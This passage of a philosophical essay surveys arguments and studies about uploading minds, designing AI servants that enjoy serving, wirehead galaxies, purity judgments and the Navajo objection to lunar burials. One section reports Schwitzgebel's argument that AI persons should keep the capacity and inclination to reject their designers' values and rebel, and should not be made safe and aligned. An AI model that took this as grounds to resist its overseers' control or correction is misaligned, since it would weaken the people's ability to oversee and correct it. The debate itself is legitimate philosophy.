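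In the last two studies, people who said they would be disgusted by things like overhearing strangers have sex condemned the scientist more. One of these studies also asked about things like stepping in dog mess, but disgust at these made no difference. Participants did not find the story especially revolting, and on average rated how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even the best statistical model left about two thirds of the differences in people's verdicts unexplained.

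Laakasuo and colleagues also varied the story. In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and the choice made no significant difference. With about 40 people reading each version, only a fairly large difference would have shown up. In the second library study, it made no difference whether his heart stopped or kept beating. The researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself, whatever the new medium and whether or not the body dies. But his brain stopped in both versions, so anyone who equates death with brain death would have thought he died in both. A better test would compare this story with one in which the scientist walks away unharmed and leaves a copy behind.

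The researchers also inferred that participants did not see uploading as dying, because those who feared death more approved of uploading more, as did those who condemned suicide. The evidence about suicide is unclear, because the paper describes high scores on its suicide scale as approval in one place and as condemnation in another. The link with fear of death suggests that some people see uploading as an escape from death. But the participants who condemned the scientist may have been the ones who thought he had killed himself.

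*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) was a larger follow-up that used the same story with 1,007 English speakers. People who were more prone to sexual disgust again approved less, with a correlation of −0.32, and this link held after the researchers allowed for political conservatism. People who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several approved more (0.26), as did people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends (0.18). The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy and turned to Machiavellianism only after that link did not hold up.

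*The dark path to eternal life* did not cover participants' beliefs about an afterlife, but *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) analyses those beliefs in the same 1,007 people. On a seven-point scale, average approval of mind uploading was 4.58 among those who believed that the conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91, still close to neutral, among those who believed that it survives. Those who felt that their own lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests an explanation that has little to do with defilement. Someone who expects her soul to go on to a better life may object out of concern for what happens to the person, because she thinks that a computer cannot hold the soul or that uploading would keep it from where it belongs.

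People who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn uploading, but that does not show whether they are right. Dismissing their view because of this correlation would also mean dismissing the view of people who approve, since approval is more likely among people who fear death or like to manipulate others. The findings do not support defenders of repugnance either, because nobody has shown that people more prone to sexual disgust are better at recognising violations of human nature.

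The correlations also do not show which of the three objections to uploading people had in mind. The approval scale included items on whether the scientist had acted immorally and deserved punishment, but none on whether he was still alive. Someone who thought he had killed himself and left a talking machine behind could condemn him without believing he had defiled anything, and people who are easily disgusted may be more inclined to think he had killed himself.

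## Minds designed to enjoy serving

When a servant designed to love serving says it is glad to exist, people have more reason to doubt it than if an upload said the same, because the servant's makers chose what would please it and did so for their own benefit. Many therefore suspect that the servant is a victim, however sincerely it denies this. Others object to the character of the servant or its makers, in which case building it could be wrong even if it wronged nobody.

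### The case for willing servants

Petersen defends building a robot that loves clean laundry. He accepts that it is wrong to enslave a person, whatever the person is made of, but he thinks slavery involves forcing people to work against their will, and nobody has to force a robot that wants to do the laundry. His defense requires that the robot have this desire from the start. He agrees that it would be wrong to overwrite an existing person's desires with servile ones she would have rejected.

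Petersen argues that a robot's love of laundry can be its own, however odd or convenient for us it may seem. A robot might find it just as odd that people like tea, and we think of our tastes as ours even though we did not choose the design that gives us them. Retrievers love fetching because people bred them to, and it would be unkind to stop them. If we made a retriever much more intelligent without changing what it enjoys, it would fetch more resourcefully, and it is not obvious that we would wrong it by throwing the stick. On this view, the laundry robot flourishes as we do, by getting what it really wants.

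Most people would be horrified if someone engineered human beings to be eager servants, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and many infer that engineering robots this way would be just as wrong. Petersen shares the horror but finds no ethical theory that both explains it and applies to robots. An Aristotelian can say that engineering human beings away from their natural function damages their well-being, but a robot has only the function its designers give it. On a Kantian view, letting a robot do laundry respects its choice if it can choose its own ends, and otherwise wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine.

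A follower of Mill can object that the robot has lower pleasures instead of higher ones, such as the pleasures of friendship and philosophy. Petersen takes this objection the most seriously, and his answer depends on who would otherwise have had the higher pleasures.

### Lives that would not otherwise exist

Suppose an engineer can build either a laundry robot whose life will contain 40 units of welfare or a philosopher robot whose life will contain 60. If she builds the laundry robot, it is not 20 units worse off than it could have been, because the philosopher would have been somebody else, with different desires and abilities. The laundry robot could only have had its 40 units or never have existed.

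This is the non-identity problem, which also arises in Parfit's example of a generation that uses up its resources and, as a result, has different children than it would have had otherwise. We normally harm people by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If an act determines who will exist, and those people have lives worth living, it seems to harm none of them, whatever their lives lack. Some philosophers reach this conclusion because they think we cannot compare existing with never existing, so creating someone makes them neither better nor worse off. Others do compare the two, and conclude that a joyful life is at least no worse than never existing.

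Petersen adds that a robot maker often chooses whether to add a mind, not which of two minds to create. It may be wrong to replace a dissatisfied Socrates with a satisfied fool, but it is harder to object to adding a satisfied fool where there would have been nobody. If adding such a mind made the world a little worse, so would every new dolphin. Petersen admits that this reasoning leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this hard to accept, and Petersen has no solution.

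Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may do her no harm, but he has overridden her choice. In an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka that is closer to the case of the robots, a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery, but the child's life will still be better than no life at all. Hardly anyone would deny that the couple acted wrongly. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, imagines parents who have a child only on the condition that they will painlessly kill it after nine happy years, so that they can spend their money on other things.

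These examples show that an act can wrong someone who owes their existence to it. But Kavka's child has to work for an owner against its will, and the nine-year-old loses the rest of its life. Nobody does anything like this to a laundry robot that may quit whenever it likes. Bales therefore also relies on a principle Smolkin proposed in 1999, that we wrong someone by creating them if their life will lack a central good they need to flourish, such as autonomy.

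The non-identity problem removes most welfare-based objections to creating a servant with a good life, but not rights-based ones. One can still say that the engineer made the world worse by creating a mind with 40 units of welfare instead of one with 60. But that complaint is not made on anyone's behalf, and it has nothing to do with servitude, since it applies equally to an engineer who builds a philosopher with a mediocre life instead of one with a happy life.

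### Choosing somebody else's life plan

In 2006 the philosopher Mark Walker argued that building robot nannies that want nothing more than to look after children would be a form of slavery. In Chomanski's summary, the makers harm such beings by dictating their life plans. Maciej Musiał argued in 2017 that makers impair a being's autonomy by selecting its desires before it exists, and that this lopsided relationship stops it from forming its own identity. Although Walker speaks of harm, both objections are mainly rights-based, since the victim is the servant, who had a claim to decide what to do with its life.

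Pruss (2026) goes further and objects to making any person as an artefact. We make artefacts to serve our purposes, so he argues that making a person as one treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if our purpose is for the person to live its own free life, because we have no right to impose any purpose on a person. If he is right, making any artificial person is wrong, whether free or servile, so his argument cannot explain why making servants seems worse. It may also imply that some parents act wrongly. Couples sometimes have a second child to give the first one company, and few people think this alone wrongs the second child. Pruss can answer that a designer also fixes a person's basic purposes in life, which no parent can do.

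Bales doubts that selecting a being's desires is always wrong. If we learned that a god had designed us, we would not conclude that we had never been autonomous. He thinks designers can preserve a being's autonomy if they choose its goals with its flourishing in mind and leave it considerable freedom in how it pursues them.

### The argument from autonomy

Bales's own argument concerns beings about as intelligent as humans whose every desire relates to their servitude. It runs roughly as follows:

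1. To be autonomous is to govern oneself, and this depends partly on one's relations with others and on how one came to have one's desires.
2. People are less autonomous if they lack self-respect, or if others gave them their desires by illegitimate means.
3. A willing servant lacks self-respect, because whatever it wants, it wants because somebody else wants something.
4. Its makers gave it those desires so that they could use it as a tool, which is illegitimate.
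5. So making a willing servant impairs its autonomy.
6. We have strong reasons not to impair anyone's autonomy, even when the being would not otherwise exist.
7. So, all else being equal, we ought not to make willing servants.

To support the first premise, Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious and quite happy, until the dean hypnotises her into sharing Ann's values. They now have much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous, so the difference must lie in how each acquired her values.

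Everybody's desires have outside causes, so Bales has to distinguish hypnosis from an ordinary upbringing. On Mele's account, an influence is illegitimate if it compels someone, and makers compel a new being if they give it desires that it is practically unable to shed. A mere servant has only such desires. Humans may start life with some too, such as desires for food and warmth, but we go on to acquire many others that we can revise. Bales prefers to say that an influence is illegitimate if it disrespects a person's agency, as turning somebody into a tool does.

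The two accounts may disagree about the blissful galaxies. A mind that has only ever wanted bliss cannot give up that desire, so on Mele's account its makers have impaired its autonomy, assuming it does enough to count as an agent. This is less clear on the account Bales prefers, because the makers do not use the mind for anything.

The third premise is the easiest to resist. It fits a servant that wants whatever its owner wants, and vacuums only because somebody would like a clean room. Petersen's robot loves clean laundry itself, and would still love it if humans switched to disposable clothes. Bales accepts that his complaint about the content of a servant's desires does not directly apply to such a robot, and relies instead on its makers' reasons for giving it this love. But that implies two robots with identical minds could differ in autonomy because a laundry firm built one, while the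 other's maker was an eccentric who thought loving laundry would be a delightful way to live. Ann and Beth also differ only in their histories, but Beth, unlike either robot, had her own values before the dean replaced them.

Bales's conclusion also does not apply to every mind designed to serve. He thinks that makers can ensure that a mind serves humans to some extent without impairing its autonomy, provided that it has a broader range of desires. He does not object to breeding Labradors, which want many things unrelated to humans and often want to keep fetching long after people want to stop.

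### Self-respect

The link between servility and self-respect goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hill, who in 1973 described a wife utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She may be perfectly content, but Hill thought she lacked self-respect because she did not take her own rights seriously.

Schwitzgebel and Garza take a stranger example from the novelist Douglas Adams. An intelligent cow walks up to a restaurant table, recommends its rump and looks forward to killing itself for the diners' meal. When one diner asks for a salad, the cow is offended. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the cow has the same moral standing as the diners and should see that its life matters more than their dinner. They think it fails in its duties to itself, but they blame its makers for this.

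They also imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly die to spare his owner a 1 per cent chance of death. If a hundred such butlers died to remove that risk for a hundred owners, they would save one owner on average. If the butlers' lives are worth as much as their owners', the butlers' values are badly wrong. Robo-Jeeves also has to adopt his owner's inconsistent preferences, so if the owner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the butler must too.

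Schwitzgebel and Garza find their case of Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to dive into the Sun, and it spends three days sending back discoveries before dying in ecstasy. Knowledge of the Sun might be worth dying for, so they hesitate to say the probe lacks self-respect, and they suspect there is something beautiful about it. But its history troubles them. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, encounters other ways of life, becomes a solar scientist and eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous because it had a chance to explore other values. They conclude that if we make minds with human moral standing, we should design them to appreciate their own worth and give them time to discover and change their values.

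The objection to Sun Probe is rights-based, since its makers denied it something they owed it. The objection to the cow could also be rights-based, if its makers owed it self-respect and wronged it by leaving this out. The cow's contentment would then not settle the matter, just as Manuel Wackenheim's consent did not settle it for the French judges. Or the objection could be that it is bad in itself for a person to think so little of herself, whether or not anybody has wronged her.

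Schwitzgebel now defends the second view. He asks us to imagine a being that does not recognise its own worth, and then to imagine that it does, ignoring consequences such as the cow's distress if the restaurant kills it anyway. He thinks this change would make the universe better. He admits that this will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition, so he adds an argument from consistency. It is good to recognise the worth of every other person, and it would be strange to make an exception of oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then noticed that one of them was you, you would have no reason to stop respecting that passenger.

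The mirror argument shows that servile people are mistaken about their own worth, but the claim that this mistake is bad apart from its effects still depends on the intuition. If Schwitzgebel is right about that claim, he has found a purity objection to servility.

### Safe and aligned persons

Schwitzgebel uses the value of self-respect to criticise the common research goal of making AI safe and aligned. He calls an AI system safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that safe and aligned systems lack the capacity to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression. He thinks any system with humanlike moral standing should have that capacity, so no such system should be safe and aligned. His main example is Klara, the devoted artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would give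 her life to make her owner's even modestly better. Klara may have the capacity to rebel but no wish to, so Schwitzgebel also offers a version of the argument about the inclination to rebel.

He does not object to humble work. A custodian at his university has cleaned the student cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s, and spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot could live like that and still respect itself. But it would be neither safe nor aligned, because it would quit if conditions became bad and would not hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

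Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world of delighted servants contains much pleasure and very little suffering. Others may doubt that self-respect requires a readiness to rebel. A committed pacifist would not use violence even to save her own life, but we do not infer that she thinks her life is worthless. Schwitzgebel could reply that the pacifist came to her view through reflection and might still change her mind. The objection to a safe AI person would then be that it had no such opportunity, which is the same as the objection to Sun Probe.

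Schwitzgebel also allows exceptions. He would set the rule aside if creating one safe superintelligent person were the only way to save humanity. People who think unsafe AI threatens human survival may think this exception covers most of the cases they care about. He takes the threat seriously too, and suggests we make AI systems safe and aligned only if we know they lack humanlike moral standing.

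Makers may be unable to produce the kind of servant Petersen defends. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI that an imaginary company wants to keep aligned. Even if it is permissible to make willing servants from scratch, Emma cannot come into existence wholeheartedly endorsing her servitude. The company could try to shape her values until she accepts her treatment, but it would also have to deceive her so thoroughly that she could hardly give informed consent. Bales similarly notes that training may amount to something like brainwashing if it changes desires an AI system already has. Petersen's defence does not cover such cases, because he agrees that overwriting an existing person's desires is wrong.

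### A vice in the makers

In 2019 Chomanski argued that people who design a servant to enjoy serving display the vice of manipulativeness, because they are too ready to arrange another person's choices to suit themselves. This objection applies even if the servant is autonomous and has a good life. Suppose two engineers make identical servants, one on purpose and the other by accidentally loading the wrong file. Only the first has shown the vice, though the servants are equally happy and free.

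One can object that designing minds to enjoy serving is manipulative, even if it harms no one. This is close to a purity objection, except that it finds the degradation in the makers' character, like the contempt some people might feel for those who build wireheads when they could have built a Socrates. The objection is also hard to limit to servants. An engineer who makes a mind incapable of enjoying cruelty has shaped its choices without consulting it. She could avoid this by picking its desires at random, but then some of her creations might enjoy hurting people. Most of us would prefer her to be a little manipulative, so manipulativeness seems to be a reason against designing a mind's desires, but not a decisive one.

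When people with different moral views divide resources, it matters whether a practice they object to has a victim. If Bales is right, outsiders who object to a galaxy of willing servants are speaking for the servants, who had no say in how their makers designed them. The outsiders' objection then deserves to count for the same reason as the wishes of those who pitied the hunted captives. That reason doesn't apply to outsiders who object only to the makers' character, because they aren't speaking for anyone in that galaxy.

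### From a wrong to a ban

Chomanski argues that the law should generally allow people to build willing servants, although he thinks doing so may well be immoral. One of his arguments combines Mill's harm principle with the non-identity problem. But he relies mainly on analogies, because he also wants to persuade people who reject the principle or think that the servants are harmed.

Chomanski discusses a case in which a farmer and his wife have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on the farm and one day inherit it. They raise him to be obedient and to do farm work, though they would grudgingly let him leave. Their neighbour Denny is appalled and kidnaps Ronald to have him brought up elsewhere or, in another version, locks his parents in her barn for a year. Chomanski grants that the parents may have acted immorally, but he thinks Denny's response is clearly excessive. He thinks criminal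 punishment would be excessive too, because it also relies on threats and force. He reaches the same conclusion if the parents use genetic engineering to make Ronald obedient and fond of farm work.

In another case, nuns take in newborns whom strangers leave at their convent, and raise them to disregard their own interests and put other people's needs first. The children are free to go when they grow up, but they will probably remain servile for a long time. Rand, who believes in the virtue of selfishness, breaks in with some friends, locks up the nuns and gives the children to families she approves of. Chomanski thinks she acts wrongly even if the wider community supports her. Critics could instead refuse to deal with the convent, withdraw any public funding or publish attacks on its methods.

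Chomanski answers Walker's complaint about life plans with the case of a professor who wants an intellectual heir. The professor steers a trusting student into graduate school by not mentioning other careers that would suit her equally well. This is manipulative, but nobody should go to prison for it. Slipping her a mind-control pill would be much worse, and might justify force. Chomanski argues that making servants is not comparable to giving her the pill, because the pill overrides a mind that already exists.

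He makes an exception for extreme servility, as in the cow and Robo-Jeeves, which he thinks might justify some prohibitions. But if lawmakers forbid butlers who would die to spare their owners a 1 per cent loss of welfare, they also have to decide whether to forbid those who would die only to prevent a loss of 10 or 50 per cent. Since any threshold would be partly arbitrary, he suggests a vague law against "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which each community could interpret for itself.

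Local variation would work well for a purity objection, since each group could keep what it finds degrading out of its own territory, as Bonn did with the laser games. It would work less well if extreme servility wrongs the servants. Few people would let each place decide whether to allow slavery, because slaves would lose their protection wherever most of their neighbours approved of slavery.

### Minds that never want to leave

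These analogies are persuasive partly because Denny and Rand are private citizens. We would also condemn a neighbour who locked a tax cheat in her barn, but we still want tax fraud to be a crime. Chomanski replies that punishing the professor would look just as excessive if a police chief did it. This is plausible for imprisonment, but a state could instead take away the professor's permission to advise students. Chomanski answers that the state would still have to use force if the professor ignored the ban. But food hygiene rules also depend on force, so anyone who accepts them needs a further reason to reject rules about making minds.

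A more important difference is that Ronald may come to want another life. Feinberg, who defended a child's right to an open future, observed that newborns already have a temperament and potential talents, so they partly shape themselves. Chomanski uses this to argue that designed minds may have no such right, because their makers give them their whole character. But this also weakens the comparison with the farm. We can tolerate the McDonalds' plan partly because Ronald's own nature may lead him to reject it. A designed mind may have nothing in it that would lead it to reject its makers' plan, and if it never wants to leave, the freedom to do so does not protect it.

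How serious this is depends on how the servants are designed. Chomanski assumes that servants could, with great effort, overcome their desire to serve, and Petersen compares this to Gandhi's fasts and the celibacy of priests. Among millions of such servants, some would probably leave. The servants Bales describes would stay, because they have no desire except to serve.

Chomanski also denies that it matters that parents take years to instil values while a programmer takes an instant. He imagines a person's values forming at 1 per cent a month, which would take a little over eight years, and then at 1 per cent every twenty days, every week and every day. No single increase in speed seems to change how we should judge whoever instils the values, so he infers that an instant change would be no worse. But small differences can add up to one that matters, just as a man who loses one hair at a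 time can eventually go bald. Speed may also matter because eight years gives a child time to meet people who live differently and start to argue with her parents, as Second Probe could.

Finally, a company that has designed one contented servant might copy it a billion times, while a convent can raise only a limited number of foundlings. A company with a billion willing workers could also probably ignore a boycott that might hurt a convent. If making each servant wrongs it even slightly, there are a billion victims, and states often regulate acts that would be too trivial to punish if done only once, such as tipping a bucket of dirty water into a river. If the makers' only fault is being manipulative, a billion copies are much less clearly worse than one, since the makers may have made only one decision.

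## Does it matter how much of it there is, or how far away?

Someone who objects to a billion copied servants on grounds of purity may object just as strongly to one. Groups dividing resources need to know whether an objection depends on how much of a practice there is or how far away it is. If the objection grows with the amount, the people who want the practice can ease it by doing less, and if it fades with distance, they can ease it by moving away. Neither concession helps if others object just as strongly to any amount at any distance.

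### Shrinking the practice

Suppose the objectors hold 90 galaxies, each worth 1 unit to them, and the hedonists fill ten others with wireheads. If each wirehead galaxy lowers the objectors' total by 1 unit, their total is 80. If the hedonists fill only one galaxy and leave the other nine empty, the objectors' total is 89, which is nearly as good for them as the 90 they would get from a complete ban.

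Now suppose that the objectors lose 90 units if there are any wireheads at all, so their total is 0 whether wireheads fill ten galaxies or one. If the hedonists cut back from ten galaxies to one, they would give up nine tenths of what they wanted without making the objectors any better off. The objectors would give up almost everything they own to remove the wireheads from the last galaxy, but nothing to remove them from the first nine.

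Other objectors may fall in between. If they lose 50 units from the first wirehead galaxy and 1 from each further one, they have 90 units when there are none, 40 when there is one and 31 when there are ten. Reducing the number of these galaxies helps such objectors a little, but most of their loss remains until there are none.

It can be reasonable to object to even a tiny amount of something. A country that has never executed anyone loses that record with its first execution. People who want humanity never to have made a wirehead may value a similar record. But opponents of the death penalty also think ten executions are worse than one, because each kills somebody. A purity objector who accepts that wireheads flourish can't give a similar reason for thinking that ten wireheads are worse than one.

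An objection to any amount of a practice also doesn't grow with the amount. Preventing ten galaxies of wireheads spares the objectors 90 units, and so does preventing ten million galaxies of them, but the larger ban takes a million times as much from the hedonists. So unless the objection works as a veto, it is strongest relative to the other side's loss when the practice is small.

### Two churches or fifty

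The best evidence about how amounts affect purity judgments comes from Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*. Their mere-trace hypothesis was that people judging an impure act mainly ask whether it happened at all, as they do with physical contamination. In earlier research, people disliked the idea of wearing a sweater that had belonged to an unsavoury person, even after a thorough wash. The main rival hypothesis was that amounts matter equally for all moral judgments.

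Their three studies involved 426 American adults, who rated how wrong various acts were from 0 to 100. Each act came in a low-dose and a high-dose version, with the same doses for harm and purity. For example, a hunter killed either two deer or 50, and a vandal drew graffiti on either two churches or 50. The third study used much smaller amounts. In one pair of stories, a man pricked a colleague with a knife and drew a drop or a teaspoon of blood, while another man poured a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink.

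In all three studies, a higher dose raised condemnation of harmful acts more than condemnation of impure ones. Participants rated the two kinds of act about equally wrong on average, so the smaller rise for impure acts was not due to their already being near the top of the scale. But condemnation of impure acts did rise with the dose, and Rottman and Young accept that the two kinds of judgment may differ only in degree.

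Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, reanalysed these results before repeating the research. The original analysis had assumed, in effect, that the dose mattered equally to every participant and in every story. Without that assumption, the third study's result was no longer statistically significant. Across the three studies together, though, a higher dose still added about 7.7 points less to condemnation of impure acts than to condemnation of harmful ones.

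The new study combined all 32 acts from the originals and took place at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. Translators adapted the stories, so that Moroccans read about graffiti on mosques. The researchers recruited 1,320 people and analysed the answers of 783. They excluded most of the others for failing attention checks, for instance by rating a gift to charity as seriously wrong. The effect held but was smaller, at 4.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 8.1). The conclusion was the same when they included the people who failed the checks.

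| Study | Participants | Rise in condemnation of harm | Rise in condemnation of impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Young, study 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| Rottman and Young, study 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Rottman and Young, study 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Adetula and colleagues | 783 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The African result is harder to interpret than the American ones. Participants rated the impure acts 86.6 on average at the low dose and 87.5 at the high dose, so there was little room for a rise. The harmful acts started lower, at 79.3, so some of the difference may come from the limits of the scale. Most participants also lived in cities, and nearly all had been to high school. Over a third of those who answered the question said the survey had missed the moral issues that mattered most to them, such as corruption and kidnapping.

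African participants also rated the impure acts almost as harmful as the harmful ones (78.7 against 80.2), which fits Gray's theory that people condemn impurity because they think it hurts someone. But a bigger dose raised participants' ratings of harm by only 1.7 points for the impure acts, compared with 7.4 for the harmful ones, though the theory might lead one to expect more impurity to seem worse, as more injury does. A follower of Gray can say that people believe the first act of sacrilege does nearly all the damage. Whichever explanation is right, doing less of the practice would not ease the objection much.

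All these studies concern things one person might do on Earth, such as eating part of a corpse, so applying their findings to galaxies is conjecture. They also measured how wrong people thought an act was, which is different from how much people want there to be less of it. I might think a vandal who defaces 50 churches is hardly more wicked than one who defaces two, and still be very glad if somebody cleaned 48 of the 50. To learn whether people would settle for less of a practice they object to, researchers would have to ask them what they would give up to reduce it.

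Even if people react this way to whole galaxies, they may be mistaken. Rottman and Young compare the mere-trace pattern to the American "one-drop rule", under which a single distant African ancestor was enough to end a person's supposed racial purity. People who believed in that rule sincerely felt that the amount made no difference, but their sincerity is no reason to defer to them now.

### Stains that do not come out

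Wireheading might also resemble contamination in being irreversible. Niemi, Leone and Young (2021), in *Linguistic Evidence for the Dissociation Between Impurity and Harm*, argue that people think of contamination as complete, irreversible and liable to spread, but don't think of injury this way. Part of their evidence is grammatical. We can say either "she sprayed the sink with water" or "she sprayed water into the sink", and the second allows for part of the sink staying dry. We can say "he tainted her with evil", but not "he tainted evil into her". The verb seems to imply that the taint reaches all of her, whereas an injury can be confined to a hand.

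In three small studies, Americans rated imaginary criminals and victims on a scale from 0 to 7. In the first, participants rated the criminals as both contaminated (5.1) and contaminating (5.7), as though anyone who carries a taint must pass it on. By contrast, they rated the criminals as injuring (5.9) but not injured (2.0). The pattern was weaker for victims, whom participants in that study rated as moderately contaminated (3.2) but hardly contaminating (1.8).

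The researchers then gave about 2,100 people a story about Kim, who had either mugged someone or been mugged. Participants rated her as more contaminated if she later said that no part of her felt okay (3.6) than if she said that some parts did (3.1), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Her answer did not affect how injured they thought she was. In a follow-up with 817 people, a victim who said she would never be the same again seemed more contaminated than one who was starting to recover (4.0 against 3.4). In the larger study, Kim's contamination ratings were practically the same whether or not the mugging had affected people close to her. So the stories give some support to the idea that contamination is complete and permanent, but none to the idea that it spreads. The effects were small, and a mugging is not an obvious case of defilement.

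If objectors think of wireheading as an indelible stain, the timing of a deal matters as well as its terms. They would give up a lot to prevent the first wirehead galaxy but nothing to close it down afterwards, since closing it would not remove the stain. A hedonist who expects this has a reason to build one small galaxy of wireheads before negotiations start. The objectors have a reason to demand a complete halt to such building during negotiations.

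Religious rules about purity are often more forgiving than this. In The Space Review's *The sacred Moon*, an anthropologist of religion describes a Zoroastrian scripture under which a corpse contaminates the ground for one year if it touches it and for fifty if it is buried, so the impurity wears off but lasts longer after a worse violation. Many religions also have rites for cleansing a person or a place. An objector whose tradition has such rites might accept a smaller or temporary practice if it were followed by repair. Rottman and Young suggest that people may think a small desecration needs almost as much repair as a large one, but they have not tested this.

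### Ashes on the Moon

In January 2024 a dispute arose over a plan to send a small quantity of cremated human remains to the Moon. Peregrine, a lander built by the American company Astrobotic, was due to carry them for Celestis and Elysium Space, two firms that sell memorials in space. The president of the Navajo Nation, Buu Nygren, asked the US government to delay the launch. In the Navajo Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon*, he called the plan a "profound desecration" of the Moon, which his people revere, and added that they did not oppose space exploration.

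Part of Nygren's complaint was that NASA had broken a promise. In 1998 NASA launched its Lunar Prospector spacecraft with some of the ashes of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker on board, and the next year it deliberately crashed the spacecraft into the Moon. The Navajo Nation objected after the launch, and NASA apologised and promised to consult tribes before doing anything similar. A complaint about a broken promise is rights-based, and NASA could have avoided it by consulting. But Nygren also wrote that "the moon is not a place for human remains", and consulting tribes before going ahead with the same launch would not have addressed that objection.

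NASA replied that it took the concerns seriously but had little control over a private mission, though the lander carried some of its instruments. Charles Chafer, the head of Celestis, said that people put up memorials to the dead all over the Earth without anyone calling it desecration, and that his company handled the remains with "care and reverence". He added, in a statement quoted by Native News Online, that "no one, and no religion, owns the moon" and that no religion should decide whether a mission goes ahead.

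The White House held a last-minute meeting with the Navajo Nation, but it settled nothing, and the rocket took off on 8 January. Peregrine then leaked propellant, never reached the Moon and burned up over the South Pacific. In February Nygren and the speaker of the Navajo council, Crystalyne Curley, met the head of NASA. According to the Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection*, the agency was willing to review its policies but would not firmly commit to anything before a legal review. Curley said that for the Navajo the Moon is a deity. If so, the objection is also made on behalf of the Moon itself, much like the complaint that sacrilege wrongs God.

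The amount of ash seems to have made no difference to the Navajo Nation's objection, since a few small containers are tiny compared with the Moon. KJZZ (2024), an Arizona radio station, reported that Shoemaker's were the only human ashes on the Moon at the time. If they had defiled it completely and for ever, there would have been little left to protect, yet Nygren objected to a second delivery about as firmly as his predecessor had to the first. He may have thought each burial was a new insult, however small.

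Nygren objected because of which place the Moon was, and its distance of some 240,000 miles made no difference. The same rocket carried other remains into deep space, including those of *Star Trek* creator Gene Roddenberry, but his statement asked only for the Moon to be left alone. Moving a practice can satisfy an objector who holds one place sacred. It would do less to satisfy a broader view that Nygren expressed in an address to his people. SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon* quotes him as saying that humans, animals and plants come from the Earth and "should be returned to the Earth". Taken as a general rule, this counts against burials anywhere in space. Celestis still sells them, and *Celestis books Stoke Space rocket for 2nd-ever deep space memorial flight* describes its plan for another flight beyond the Moon in late 2026.

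Keeping the ashes secret would not have helped. Nygren complained partly that nobody had told his government about them, and a deity is presumably just as defiled when her worshippers don't know.

Commentators drew opposite lessons. Barentine argues that Indigenous peoples should help decide how humans use the Moon, not merely be consulted. The Space Review's *The intersection of cultural beliefs and mythos with non-governmental space activities* warns against giving such objections weight in launch licensing, because China has lunar traditions too and could invoke them to hold up American rivals. Nothing suggests that the Navajo Nation was insincere, but the warning applies especially to objections that a trace can trigger, because someone who falsely claims to mind any amount can stop everything, while exaggerating an objection that depends on the amount can stop only a little.

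### Separation by distance

People who hope to divide the universe peacefully often rely on its size. A 2025 proposal for a "stratified utopia" would arrange ways of life in layers around the Earth. People on Earth would live much as they do now, but without atrocities such as extreme poverty. People further out would live for centuries, those beyond them would have mechanical bodies, and those further still would live as software in virtual worlds. Vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria might fill one of the outermost layers.

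This works like the Milky Way bargain, but with more layers. Suppose a group with conventional values scores all the nearby space at 100 and all the distant space at 1, and the hedonists score them the other way round. If each group gets half of both, each scores 50.5. If the conventional group takes everything nearby and the hedonists take the rest, each scores 100.

Suppose the conventional group also loses 30 units if wireheads exist anywhere. It scores 70 under the layered arrangement and 20.5 if the two groups split everything equally, so it should still prefer the layers. But the layers don't prevent the 30-unit loss. To avoid that, the conventional group would have to get the hedonists to give up wireheading in a moral trade, or stop minding that wireheads exist.

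The proposal includes information barriers so that people in the inner layers would not know what goes on further out. These barriers would remove the 30-unit loss if it came from distress, but not if it came from the wireheads' existence.

The barriers would also be bad for the people inside them, who would live shorter and perhaps worse lives without learning that anything else was possible. The proposal would let them move outwards when they died, if they would approve on reflection. Until then they would have a complaint about their autonomy, and it would be strange to answer a purity objection by wronging the objectors' children.

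The plan makes an exception for contested sacred sites. Some Jews would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and Muslims would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Distance cannot separate these groups because both care about the same hill, and no barrier could hide from worshippers which building stood there. The plan assumes that such conflicts are uncommon and that people with familiar values will keep caring mainly about what is near them. Someone who wants no wireheads anywhere does not fit that assumption. She has no use for distant galaxies herself, but she objects to wireheads there too, so the whole universe is contested in the way the Temple Mount is.

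### The practice or the knowledge of it

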